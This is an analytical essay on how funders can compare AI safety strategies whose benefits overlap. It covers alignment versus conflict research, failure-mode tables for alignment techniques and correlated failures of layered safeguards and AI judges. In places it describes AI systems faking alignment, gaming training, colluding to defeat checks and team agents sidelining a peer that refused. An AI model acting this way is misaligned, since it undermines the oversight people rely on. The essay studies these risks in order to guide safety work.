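# Comparing AI safety strategies whose effects overlap: marginal impact and counterfactual value

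## What it means for one safety strategy to capture another's effects

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One of its main aims is to lower catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI causes an irreversible disaster for humanity. Researchers, companies and governments pursue several strategies to lower this risk, and two strategies often have some of the same benefits. The value of funding one then depends on whether the other goes ahead.

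Suppose a funder can pay for one of two research programmes. The first studies intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their overseers want. The second studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems that act for different people, companies or states. If the first programme succeeds, each system will be trying to serve people who mostly do not want a ruinous fight, so it will have good reason to seek a settlement, or at least consult its overseers, before starting one. Success at alignment might therefore provide much of the benefit expected from the conflict programme. Researchers disagree about how much, and the funder's decision depends on the answer.

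The comparison matters mainly when there is too little money, time or skilled staff to pursue both strategies fully, or when one strategy would draw staff or attention away from the other.

### Baselines and margins

Judging a strategy requires a baseline, which is what would happen without the strategy, including what other people would then do. Counterfactual impact is the value of the outcome with an action minus the value of the outcome without it. In *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so the donors would most likely have given that £1,000 to some other charity, though a particular campaign may still bring in new money. If that other gift is the baseline, the fundraiser's counterfactual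 impact is what their own charity achieves with the money minus what the other charity would have achieved, which is negative if their own charity is less effective. A safety funder has the same problem whenever an AI company might have paid for the research itself.

Marginal value is the value that one more unit of effort, or one more strategy, adds given everything else people are doing. Average value is the total benefit a strategy would have on its own, divided by its cost. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, an online glossary entry, illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose 1,000 people have worked in an area and each has produced 10 units of value, while one more person would add 5. The average would still be just under 10 with the newcomer included, but the newcomer should base their decision on the 5 units they would add.

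In that example, the shortfall comes from diminishing returns within a single area, perhaps because the first people to arrive took the best projects. A second strategy can also be worth less than its average value suggests because the first strategy has already produced part of the same benefit.

### Overlap, capture and what is left

Overlap is the part of two strategies' benefits that either would deliver without the other. Strategy A captures strategy B to the extent that pursuing A also delivers B's benefits. A commenter in a 2013 exchange on the forum LessWrong called this "strategy-swallowing". B's residual value is what it still adds once A is in place.

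For example, suppose a bridge would carry 10,000 travellers a day across a river and a ferry would carry 1,000. Of the ferry's passengers, 900 could use the bridge just as well, and the other 100 want to reach an island that the bridge misses. The overlap is therefore 900 journeys a day. Once the bridge is in place, the ferry has a residual value of 100 journeys a day, so the bridge captures 90% of the ferry's benefit. The ferry captures only 9% of the bridge's benefit, because the bridge would still add 9,100 journeys a day if the ferry were already running. Capture is thus a matter of degree, and it need not be symmetric because the same overlap can be a different share of each total.

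Even if the bridge captures most of the ferry's effects, the ferry may still be worth running, because its residual value has to be weighed against its cost. If a small boat costs very little, a hundred island journeys a day may be well worth the money, and may even be better value than a footpath on the bridge.

Strategies are substitutes if each lowers the other's marginal value, as the bridge and the ferry do. They are complements if each raises it, as a left shoe does for a right one. The usual mathematical picture of complements is multiplication. *When causes multiply*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with a society that is destitute both economically and culturally. Put every resource into the economy and the result may be a rich dystopia; put everything into culture and people will have beautiful art and die early of hunger and disease. The post borrows a formula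 from economics in which the outcome is a product, with each input raised to a power:

outcome = constant × (economic resources)^γ × (cultural resources)^δ

The exponents γ and δ are output elasticities. Each is the percentage by which the outcome rises when the corresponding input rises by 1%. If the benefits of two causes add up, the money should go to whichever does more good per dollar. If they multiply as in the formula, the best split of resources follows the ratio γ : δ, so a cause with ten times the elasticity of the other gets ten times as much.

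A commenter on the post replied that this multiplying effect seldom matters for global causes. One donor community can change the total risk of extinction or the world poverty rate by only a tiny proportion, so the multiplying effect between them is also tiny, while diminishing returns within each cause can be large. That seems right at the global scale. The commenter also said that multiplication becomes important where a few actors control the key quantities. Some branches of safety research are probably small enough for a single large funder to be such an actor.

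Two strategies can also be substitutes in one respect and complements in another. Aligned AI systems would reduce the need for research on conflict, but guidance on how a system should bargain on its overseers' behalf is much more useful if the system follows guidance.

### Four strategies

Alignment researchers study how to train and check individual AI systems. Developers train models on people's judgements of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on feedback that a model generates from written principles. They then test and monitor the trained models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews these methods and their remaining problems, including goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

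Cooperation and conflict research concerns what happens between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; in collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The remedies under study include ways for agents to make credible promises, ways to share private information without being exploited, and tests that put several models together. Developers now mostly test models one at a time. Some people in the field justify the work by the danger of catastrophe. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats catastrophic bargaining failure between powerful AI systems as an existential risk of its own.

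Delegation means leaving a piece of safety work to later AI systems instead of doing it now, in the hope that capable and trustworthy systems will do the research faster and better than people can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a common view that takes this hope to an extreme, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose control of the future, or succeed and then use aligned AI to solve every other problem. If that view were correct, alignment research would capture the effects of nearly every other strategy. The paper rejects it because some challenges will arrive before any aligned superintelligent system (one far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field), and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before such a system exists. These objections concern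 particular tasks with particular deadlines, so people could still delegate much of the other work.

Policy work to slow or coordinate development ranges from limits on particular products to a general halt. In a passage that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, calls for all development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Hammond and colleagues consider narrower restrictions on certain systems of interacting agents, and point to stock exchanges, where automatic circuit breakers suspend trading when prices move too sharply. They leave open what equivalent rules for AI agents should contain and whether such rules would be feasible. Open-source agents are hard to control after release, and the data, infrastructure and people involved are spread over many jurisdictions.

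A halt of the kind the Institute wants is largely a way to gain time, so much of its value depends on how alignment researchers use that time. This makes the halt and alignment research complements until the alignment problem is solved. If someone solved it tomorrow, most of the case for the halt would disappear.

### How far alignment captures conflict research

The funder's two programmes overlap unevenly, as the bridge and the ferry do, with alignment capturing much more of the other programme's effects than the reverse. Successful alignment would remove some causes of conflict directly. A system that learns a preference for harming its rivals during training, against its developers' wishes, is misaligned, so preventing this is already part of alignment research. Better bargaining between AI systems, however, would do little to stop a single misaligned system from acting against its developers,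 and it could make matters worse if misaligned systems used their new skill to collude.

Solving alignment would still leave conflict between AI systems that faithfully serve different people. Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning each agent with its own principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts, cannot by itself prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the same claim about bargaining failure and adds that people cannot safely delegate the solution to the AI systems themselves. If both claims hold, conflict research keeps some value even after alignment succeeds, though neither claim establishes how much.

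An alignment programme that fails captures nothing, so the degree of capture depends on the programme's chance of success as well as on what success would bring. It also depends on what "alignment" means. Hammond and colleagues note that some writers use the word in a thick sense, on which an aligned system is one whose actions are good or beneficial. In that sense, a disastrous war between aligned systems is nearly a contradiction, and alignment captures conflict research by definition, even if nobody has learned how to prevent a war. The thin sense, intent alignment, leaves open whether aligned systems could fight such a war, and is the one to use when comparing budgets.

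### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about these strategies often answer one question with evidence that belongs to another.

Judging which strategy is better alone means comparing each with a world that has neither. The relevant measure is average value, or total value if cost doesn't matter, and alignment research may well be much better by that measure.

A funder with one more grant to give needs to know which strategy adds more now, given the work already under way. Effective Altruism Concepts distinguishes absolute from marginal priority. The area that deserves the largest share of the world's resources may be a poor place for the next dollar if it is already well funded and its returns are diminishing. So a funder can consistently believe that alignment is the most important problem in AI safety and that the next grant should go to conflict research. A funder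 can also accept that conflict would be terrible and still decline to fund work on it, because alignment would prevent most of it anyway.

Overlapping effects also raise the question of who deserves credit. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives an example. Victoria hears about effective altruism through GWWC, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income, and she gives $1 million to charities that she finds only through ACE, which evaluates animal charities. The benefit would not have happened without all three, so each can claim the whole of it as counterfactual impact, and the claims add up to three times the good actually done. Dividing the credit fairly may matter for reputations and for how well the organisations get on, but a funder deciding on the next grant needs to know only what difference that grant would make. 80,000 Hours is right to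 prioritise getting more good done, whoever does it.

The last question is whether either strategy is enough for safety, and recent writers are mostly sceptical that alignment is. Großmann argues that even perfectly aligned systems can form harmful collectives, and that technical alignment should accompany, not replace, political and institutional measures. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason from game theory. When several capable agents respond to one another, their choices can settle into more than one stable pattern, and nothing guarantees that the one they reach is good for the group, even if every agent meets its specification exactly.

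Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single models and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks were consultancy briefs based on misconduct that American regulators had pursued, such as raising a regional bank's profits, and two were software projects. The teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's published guidelines less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale in the consultancy tasks. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded every refusal. The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents with a narrow sub-task lost sight of the wider ethical constraints, and when one agent refused to take part,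 the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

This is decent evidence that aligning each model separately does not make a team of them aligned. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because the researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics and the agents in each team shared one goal, so it does not directly show how systems working for rivals would behave. The remaining gap between teams and single agents may also be easy to close. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which studied only Claude models, found that appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared document of safety specifications brought teams back to the single-agent standard. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap.

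Even if alignment is not enough, conflict research may also be unable to reduce the risk that remains, so this does not show that the funder should give it the grant. Hammond and colleagues concede that in the worst case, when the principals are bitterly opposed, agents that serve them faithfully can do less to improve the outcome. They also think that such purely hostile situations are fairly rare, and that well-meaning parties often end up in conflicts that neither wanted. The case that conflict research adds value beyond alignment is strongest for these unwanted conflicts.

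## Checking how far two strategies overlap

A funder who suspects that strategy A captures the value of strategy B can check in two ways. The first is to ask whether B would still matter if A succeeded, and whether it would still matter if A failed. The second is to list what would make each strategy fail and look for causes that appear on both lists. The first check suits a pair like alignment and conflict research, where success at one might make the other unnecessary. The second suits safeguards that developers use together in the hope that one will work when another fails.

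### When conflict research makes a difference

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked what research aimed specifically at preventing conflict between AI systems would achieve beyond alignment research and ordinary technical progress. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* is a sequence of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human capabilities.

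Clifton and his co-authors assume that war between such systems could be disastrous for people. They count only unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would endorse after proper reflection. They leave plainly unjustified wars ordered by a government out of the comparison because neither alignment research nor technical work on conflict could do much about them.

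On their account, conflict research makes a difference only if both of these statements are true:

1. Either conflict isn't costly to the AI systems themselves, or systems capable of starting a costly conflict may still be incapable of avoiding it.
2. Either intent alignment isn't sufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict, or it isn't necessary for reducing the risk of it.

If statement 1 is false, AI systems will avoid war without help, so conflict research is pointless whether or not alignment succeeds. If statement 2 is false, conflict research adds nothing to alignment work, because successful alignment would prevent all the unendorsed conflict that anyone could prevent, and if alignment failed, conflict researchers could change nothing.

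### Would capable AI systems fight at all?

War between rational parties is puzzling because there is usually a settlement they would all prefer to fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post in the sequence, Clifton gives three main reasons they might fight anyway.

Costly conflict can arise because the parties lack information about each other. A country may think its rival so likely to give in that attacking is a good gamble, while the rival cannot prove its strength without exposing a weakness. The parties may also be unable to make binding promises. A country may attack a rising neighbour now because the neighbour cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. Or each side may commit in advance to accepting only certain settlements, and the two commitments may be incompatible. Clifton argues informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, these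 are the only causes of costly conflict between parties that maximise expected value.

The best objection is that very capable AI systems would handle these problems far better than countries do. Two systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and pass back only the information needed to reach a bargain. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other.

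Clifton accepts that this is a reason for optimism but doubts that it settles the matter. A system racing its rivals may not have time to build a more transparent successor. Systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect an opponent's inner workings. And some future civilisations may be so complex that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

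The worries about haste and timing apply mainly to an early period, and they depend on the order in which AI systems acquire different abilities, which nobody knows. Incompatible commitments are harder to deal with, because proving your commitment doesn't help if the other side has already made a conflicting one. The parties could still reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand to try bargaining again whenever their commitments clash.

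The remaining possibility under statement 1 is that a system loses nothing by its own standards when it fights. A purely spiteful system would want whatever its rival didn't want. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. Clifton calls these extremes "prima facie quite unlikely". Milder versions matter more, because a little spite or a taste for risk makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

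More skill at bargaining isn't always better. An AI system that can make its threats more credible may make more of them and carry more of them out. A funder should therefore check that strategy B does good before working out how much of that good strategy A captures.

### If alignment succeeds, and if it fails

Suppose that alignment has succeeded. Conflict research may then seem redundant, because an aligned system can consult its overseers before it starts a conflict.

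Clifton and colleagues describe situations in which asking the overseers would not be enough. An AI system might lock itself or its successors into a design that cannot share information credibly or commit to an agreement. The peaceful options would then be gone by the time a dispute began, even if the overseers were still available. AI systems might also unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, leading them to approve a conflict they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to intervene while the system acted on a misunderstanding of what they wanted.

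None of these scenarios has a probability estimate. Locking in a bad design seems the most plausible, since it requires little more than haste. A catastrophe that cuts off the overseers seems less important, because one disaster has to happen before conflict research can help prevent another.

For aligned systems, Clifton proposes a kind of manual advising overseers on which ways of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. It would only need to give the first aligned systems a good enough start to avoid catastrophic commitments while they and their overseers worked out the rest of the theory of bargaining. The most serious objection to writing it now is that the research could be delegated to aligned AI later.

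If alignment fails, the manual is nearly useless. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that developers could still influence how prone to conflict the system is, but only by changing its training before it starts "playing the training game". A system does this when it behaves well because it understands that it is in training and that good scores serve its own ends.

Competitive training is the clearest example. If developers keep whichever system beats its rivals, a system can gain as much by lowering a rival's score as by raising its own, and it may come to value harming others. Developers who stop selecting systems this way remove one source of spite. They need to predict only that such selection favours hostility, not what the system will end up wanting.

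Because people have little control over a misaligned system, Clifton et al. expect more from coarse changes to its goals than from attempts to fine-tune how it bargains. Even the case for coarse changes assumes that the system's goals form before it starts gaming its training, that competitive selection produces spite, and that the spite carries over to situations outside training.

Failed alignment could also lead to war between AI systems and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in this case, partly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work. If so, some of the tools that conflict researchers study, such as ways to verify a rival's strength, might help here too. That would add to their residual value when alignment fails, but only if people could use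 them against a more capable opponent.

The parts of "conflict research" overlap with alignment to very different degrees, as considering both alignment success and failure shows. Removing hostile tendencies from a model is already part of alignment research. Guidance on bargaining matters mostly if alignment succeeds, while research on how systems develop hostile preferences matters most if it fails. Clifton and his co-authors tentatively pick these last two as among the most promising directions, and a funder who already supports alignment would do better to fund them than the whole conflict programme.

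This check gives the funder a list of situations in which B keeps some value, but not their probabilities. Clifton et al. expect disagreement about conflict research to be mostly quantitative, about how likely and how large different conflicts would be and how well the remedies would work. The list at least shows which probabilities the funder needs to estimate.

### Listing what would make each strategy fail

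Developers often apply several safeguards to one system, an approach known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that every current technique has flaws, but that several layers together can protect much better than one. Combining layers helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked this for seven alignment techniques. Two of them are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF). The other five are less familiar:

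- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **AI debate:** two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
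- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, developers train the systems on the combined result, and the process repeats.

A failure mode, in Dung and Mai's sense, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that might affect many techniques at once:

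- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability growth:** AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models develop a strong tendency, early in training, to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat a technique in which one system checks another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
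- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai filled in their table by argument rather than experiment. For example, they hold that RLHF is vulnerable to capability growth because people cannot reward true statements if they can't tell which statements are true. Some entries rest on analogy. They mark RLAIF as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF, although the original experiment on emergent misalignment mainly used OpenAI models, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI trains those with AI feedback. Dung and Mai describe the whole analysis as highly exploratory.

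In the version below, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable and "?" means Dung and Mai found it unclear. Brackets show where their written discussion differs from their table.

| Technique | Cost | Capability growth | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
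| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? (text: yes) | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (text: may be) | no (text: may be) | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap heavily. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs only in that its feedback comes from people, so there is no second AI system to collude with. These are also the inexpensive techniques that fit easily into current training. A developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

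Dung and Mai find AI debate and representation engineering complementary. A deceptive system might fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering, in turn, doesn't depend on a human judge following the argument or on two debaters staying honest rivals. Dung and Mai go slightly too far in describing representation engineering as prone to deception but to none of debate's weaknesses, since both techniques are vulnerable to bad generalisation according to their own table and text. This is the only entry out of seven that the two techniques share, so the claim that the pair covers almost everything still holds.

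However, this pairing depends heavily on the "no" entered for debate under deception. Dung and Mai base that entry on formal results showing that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions, and they concede that it is an open question whether debate works in practice. Deception and collusion may also have a common cause. If two debaters come from the same training process and both are pretending to be aligned, they may be more likely to collude, and the same pretence could defeat representation engineering. Two techniques can therefore fail together even when the failure modes that defeat them are in different columns.

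### Where the table and the text disagree

The disagreement over iterated amplification is the more serious one. Dung and Mai mark it in their table as safe from both deception and collusion, but they write in the text that, because it can produce systems of superhuman ability, the systems working on different sub-tasks may be prone to deceive or collude. They later write that deception may threaten every technique except debate and Scientist AI, which agrees with the earlier passage rather than the table. A "yes" in the table would be more consistent, since they mark weak-to-strong generalisation as vulnerable to deception on equally hedged grounds, though a question mark would also be fair given the "may be".

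With both changes, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, only one fewer than RLHF. This undermines Dung and Mai's recommendation to pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification because they have the fewest failure modes. Representation engineering has two failure modes and costs much less than either. Dung and Mai already thought Scientist AI was more tractable than iterated amplification, and the corrected entries strengthen the case for preferring it.

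For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under capability growth, but the text concludes that it is a failure mode. A very capable system might become an agent without being designed as one, or might manipulate people without being an agent. Scientist AI would still have few failure modes if this entry were changed, but the change matters if a developer wants Scientist AI as a backup for RLHF. The two have no definite failure mode in common in the table, but according to the text both may fail when AI becomes extremely capable, which is when a backup would be most valuable.

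On either reading, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes, so they look even more complementary than the pair Dung and Mai recommend. But combining them may not be practical, because Scientist AI needs a new kind of training and nobody yet knows how well other techniques would work with it. Scientist AI's high cost is also an unusual failure mode, because a developer who refuses to pay for it ends up with one fewer layer of protection.

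The finding about the cluster of cheap techniques is the most useful result for a funder, and it doesn't depend on any of the disputed entries. These discrepancies are in the October 2025 version; Dung and Mai published a conference version in July 2026.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Dung and Mai show how much correlation between failures matters with an example of ten safety layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add nothing.

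Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to model this is to suppose that with probability *c* some common cause defeats every layer at once, and that otherwise each layer fails independently with probability *q*. The probability that all *n* layers fail is then:

P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

Let the common cause have a probability of 5%, and keep each layer's total failure rate at 10%. Then 0.10 = 0.05 + 0.95*q*, so *q* is about 5.3%. The results are:

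| Number of layers | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.26% |
| 3 | 5.01% |
| 10 | 5.00% |

The second layer removes 4.7 percentage points of risk and the third removes a quarter of a point. The next seven together remove only about a hundredth of a point, because extra layers can't reduce the 5% risk from the common cause. A developer with two layers who halved the probability of the common cause, and changed nothing else, would cut the risk from about 5.3% to 2.8%, a far larger reduction than eight extra layers would achieve.

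This result assumes that the common cause always defeats every layer. If it instead gave each layer an independent 90% chance of failing, ten layers would leave a risk of about 1.7%. Dung and Mai's table doesn't separate these cases, because a "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. Two techniques marked "yes" for the same condition might fail together every time it arises, or only occasionally.

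For two layers, the correlation between their failures gives the answer directly. If the layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation is ρ, then:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% plus 9% times ρ. The common cause in the example gives a correlation of about 0.47. The second layer is still well worth having, since it nearly halves the risk.

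### Measuring the overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the correlation between real safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the source of the two-layer formula. They tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight language models, trying to get 100 kinds of harmful behaviour past each safeguard separately. They then checked whether the same behaviours got past different safeguards.

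On the main model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that included the one very strong safeguard. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model in separate runs, the results correlated at 0.62 on average, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from this baseline. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful behaviours are easier to produce than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of it.

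The results do not show that the safeguards fail independently. The correlation between them was well above zero, and the experiment could not show how much of it came from the safeguards themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all the layers together, more attacks got through than they had predicted from testing each layer separately, in every comparison precise enough to be informative. The study covers one set of safeguards and two weak models, so its numbers may not carry over to current systems. A developer could copy the method, but without the baseline could easily mistake differences in the difficulty of test cases for a weakness in the safeguards.

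There is more evidence about AI models that act as judges. Developers use these models to grade answers and sometimes to provide the feedback in RLAIF, so the judges' shared mistakes matter for safety, even though most of these studies used ordinary language or reasoning tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula:

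effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

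Some of those 51 questions may be contestable, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. Still, a panel whose members were all wrong at once 5% of the time illustrates how a common cause can make errors coincide.

Other studies find the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, answers from 30 different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. An audit of that study's answer key found too few mistakes to explain the result. Together these studies are good evidence that different AI models make many of the same mistakes. They provide much less evidence about the overlap between a model that judges answers and a safeguard that works in some other way.

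### Signs of a misjudged overlap

Two strategies can look independent because different people work on them and describe them in different terms, even though both rely on the same assumption. RLHF and AI debate differ in practice, but both assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. We can find this kind of overlap by supposing that an assumption is false and checking which strategies would still work. The same check can show that one strategy depends on another that it seemed able to replace. For example, guidance on how aligned AI should bargain may be useful if alignment succeeds, but it fails if alignment fails, so it cannot protect against that failure.

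Shared data are harder to spot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors, so a model from a different company may not give an independent second opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The cause might be similar training data, an over-literal reading of the instructions or genuine disagreement among the human raters, but the study could not establish which.

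Tests can also miss the shared errors they are meant to reveal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. A developer who tests a safeguard with a judge that has the same blind spot will therefore overrate the safeguard. Comparing several judges doesn't solve this, because an error they all accept produces no disagreement, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. Developers need some evidence from outside the group of judges, such as answers that people have checked independently.

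A single label can also cover different effects. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that "diversity" of safeguards could mean that different harmful behaviours get past each safeguard, that different inputs get past each one, or that all the safeguards together resist attack. None of these implies the others, and an earlier version of their work measured the first but described the second.

"Reducing the risk of catastrophe" is another such label, since it can mean making a catastrophe less likely or making it less terrible. Clifton and his co-authors argue for working on conflict even if alignment fails, partly because this could prevent outcomes worse than extinction. If a catastrophe is going to happen anyway, such work doesn't make it less likely, so a funder who counts only percentage points of catastrophe risk would value the work at zero, even if it prevented the worst form the catastrophe could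 take.

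## Calculating what a second strategy adds

Even with a list of the situations in which strategy B still matters, a funder needs three estimates to calculate how much B is worth: how much strategy A alone would lower catastrophe risk, how much B alone would lower it, and how much the two would lower it together.

Let v(S) be the reduction in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, that a set of strategies S brings about compared with pursuing none of them. Then:

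residual value of B = v(A and B) − v(A)

Suppose that A alone cuts the risk by 8 points, B alone by 5, and both together by 9. It may help to think of A as a large alignment programme and B as a smaller conflict programme, but the numbers are invented and are not evidence about either. The residual value of B is 9 − 8 = 1 point, and the residual value of A, if B comes first, is 9 − 5 = 4 points. The other quantities follow from the same three numbers:

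overlap = v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B) = 8 + 5 − 9 = 4 points

share of B that A captures = overlap ÷ v(B) = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

share of A that B captures = overlap ÷ v(A) = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

The joint figure is usually the hardest to estimate, because people who study a strategy tend to study it alone. Errors in it also distort the result most. If both strategies together cut the risk by 10 points instead of 9, the total is only 11% higher, but B's residual value doubles from 1 point to 2.

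Each v is an expected value, so it already allows for the chance that a strategy fails. B's residual value therefore includes both what B adds if A succeeds and what it adds if A fails. Suppose A has an even chance of success, and B would add 0.2 points if A succeeded and 1.8 if it failed. B's residual value is then the average, 1 point, of which 0.9 comes from the cases in which A fails.

### When A may not go ahead

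The funder often has to decide on B before knowing whether anyone will pursue A. Let *p* be the probability that someone will. B adds 1 point if A goes ahead and 5 points if it doesn't, so:

expected value of B = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

B is worth 3 points if *p* is 0.5 and 1.4 points if *p* is 0.9. The 4 in the formula is the overlap. For any pair of strategies, the expected value of B is v(B) minus *p* times the overlap.

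Because the formula is linear in *p*, only the funder's average estimate of *p* matters. A funder who thinks 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely can use 0.6, which gives the correct answer of 2.6 points. The formula assumes that funding B leaves *p* unchanged. If B would draw researchers away from A, the funder has to subtract the resulting loss.

### Adding costs

Now suppose A costs $20M, B costs $10M, and the funder has $30M. A third option, C, overlaps with neither and cuts the risk by 0.25 points for every $1M, however much the funder spends on it.

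By average value B looks best, at 0.5 points per $1M, followed by A at 0.4 and C at 0.25. A funder who buys in that order gets A and B, which is the worst portfolio but one:

| Portfolio | Calculation | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 9 points |
| B, with $20M on C | 5 + 5 | 10 points |
| A, with $10M on C | 8 + 2.5 | 10.5 points |
| $30M on C | 7.5 | 7.5 points |

Recalculating after each purchase improves the result but doesn't find the best one. Once the funder has bought B, A would add only 4 points for $20M, or 0.2 points per $1M, which is less than C adds. So the funder spends the remaining money on C and ends up with 10 points. Replacing B with A would raise the total to 10.5, because the swap gains 3 points for another $10M, while the same $10M spent on C gains 2.5. A funder who only considers what to add next will miss this swap, so overlapping strategies have to be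 compared as whole portfolios.

The funder does not need an exact figure for the overlap. Funding A and B is better than funding A and C only if the overlap is less than 2.5 points, which leaves B with a residual value of more than 2.5. A funder who is confident that the overlap is at least 3 can therefore choose A and C without working out whether it is 4.

The return on C matters just as much. A and B together are the best purchase if C yields less than 0.1 points per $1M, A and C if it yields between 0.1 and 0.3, and B and C if it yields between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the whole budget should go to C. Two funders who agree completely about A and B can therefore still choose differently if one of them has a better use for the last $10M.

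A smaller funder has only $10M and must choose between B and C while others decide whether to pay for A. C would add 2.5 points and B would add 5 − 4*p* on average, so B is the better choice only if *p* is below 0.625. If this funder can wait until the others have decided, they can fund B if A isn't funded and C if it is. With *p* at 0.5, that plan adds 3.75 points on average, compared with 3 for funding B immediately. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 points, minus any impact lost to the delay.

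### How health economists handle treatments that interact

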